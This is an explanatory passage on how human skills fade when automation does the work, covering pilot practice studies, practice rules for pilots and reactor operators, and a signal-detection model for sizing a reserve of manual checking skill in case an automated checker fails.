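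Pilots may also be practising the wrong skills. Eleven of the 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director on. Only two ever flew with both off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon. A pilot who steers by the flight director while the computer follows the route practises hand control, which lasts fairly well, but gets almost no practice in keeping track of the flight, a skill that fades more easily.

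Casner and colleagues think following the flight director by hand probably isn't enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend that pilots sometimes fly without it and practice navigation and diagnosis more often, in flight or in regular training. Computer-based simulators may be good enough for practicing navigation and diagnosis. They also suggest that pilots could monitor the automation more actively, but they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

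Hand flying on passenger flights works like adaptive automation on a schedule, and it similarly worsens routine performance. The pilots in the simulator missed more speeds when flying by hand than with the autopilot. Airlines can reduce the risk by choosing quiet airspace and good weather, but pilots then practise in the conditions where automation is least likely to cause trouble. Pilots need a simulator to practise diagnosing faults under pressure.

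Some rules require practice. To fly a type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. All licensed operators must also practise specified abnormal events and pass an operating test every year.

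The rules for reactor operators cover more of the problem because they include abnormal events, which operators seldom meet on an ordinary shift. But specifying those events beforehand is a drawback if operators learn to expect them. The experiment with Dutch airline pilots suggests mixing the events and not announcing them.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Hours, landings and shifts measure practice, but a person may practise a lot and still be unable to find a fault. Gan and Gan propose starting instead with the errors people must be able to catch and then working out how much skill that takes. Their model describes an organisation whose staff check work, such as software changes, with the help of an automated checker that may stop working.

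The first step is to set a target for how well people should do without the checker. The target needs two numbers, the share of errors that people catch and the share of sound work that they wrongly reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

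Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. To catch 90% of errors while rejecting 5% of sound work, people need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

The model uses the square of d′, here 8.56, because the squares for independent sources of evidence can be added. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without special training already have 0.25, so the organisation needs 8.31 units of trained skill.

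The next step allows for skill decay and for the time it takes to train people. Suppose that 10% of the skill disappears in each period, and that training started when the checker fails has its first effect four periods later. The organisation then has to rely on existing skill for four periods, during which it shrinks three times. If K is the skill it needs, q the share that survives each period and L the number of periods before training takes effect, it must start with

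K / q^(L − 1)

or 8.31 / 0.9³, which is about 11.4 units. The table shows the share of errors that people would catch if the organisation kept only the 8.31 units, and if it kept the full reserve.

| Periods since the checker failed | Starting with 8.31 units | Starting with 11.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 81% | 90% |

An organisation that exactly meets its skill target on the day of the failure would therefore fall below it soon afterwards. It could keep a smaller reserve of skill if trainees were close to finishing, or if checking by hand during the breakdown kept people in practice. It could also temporarily let people reject more work that is actually sound. Raising the share of sound work they may reject from 5% to 20% lowers the skill needed from 8.31 units to 4.26, and the reserve to about 5.8.

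The model also explains why an organisation might deliberately let its staff's skills decline. When the checker is very good, more human skill catches few additional errors, so practice seems to bring little benefit. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that bear the full consequences of missed errors and foresee the loss of skill. With the least informative of three checkers, staff and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and staff alone caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With the most informative, they caught 99.3% together and staff alone caught 21.5%. The organisation with the most informative checker had stopped routine practice altogether, but because it started rebuilding skills as soon as the checker failed, its staff caught 71.5% of errors after ten periods.

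These simulated results follow the same pattern as the lumberjack effect, but they come from a loss of skill rather than a loss of situation awareness. They depend on the assumption that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. If experts benefit more than novices from a good tool, an organisation may have a reason to keep its experts in practice. The simulation's rates of skill decay and learning are invented, so a real organisation would have to measure its own.

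An organisation could track its staff's unaided skill by planting known errors in work that experts have already verified and testing staff at intervals without the checker. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure the square of d′ with a standard error of about 0.8. Their middle organisation starts at 2.71 units and loses 0.37 in one period without practice, so a single test of that size could not detect the loss. The organisation would need more cases, longer intervals or results from many people. Casner and colleagues could give each pilot only three instrument faults in a simulator session of about five hours, which suggests how much simulator time such a measurement would take in aviation.

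Manual checking skills kept in reserve help only when people recognise that the automated checker has failed. If it keeps approving bad work, nobody starts checking by hand. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker on new cases from current work, so that a drop in its accuracy shows up before anyone declares a breakdown.
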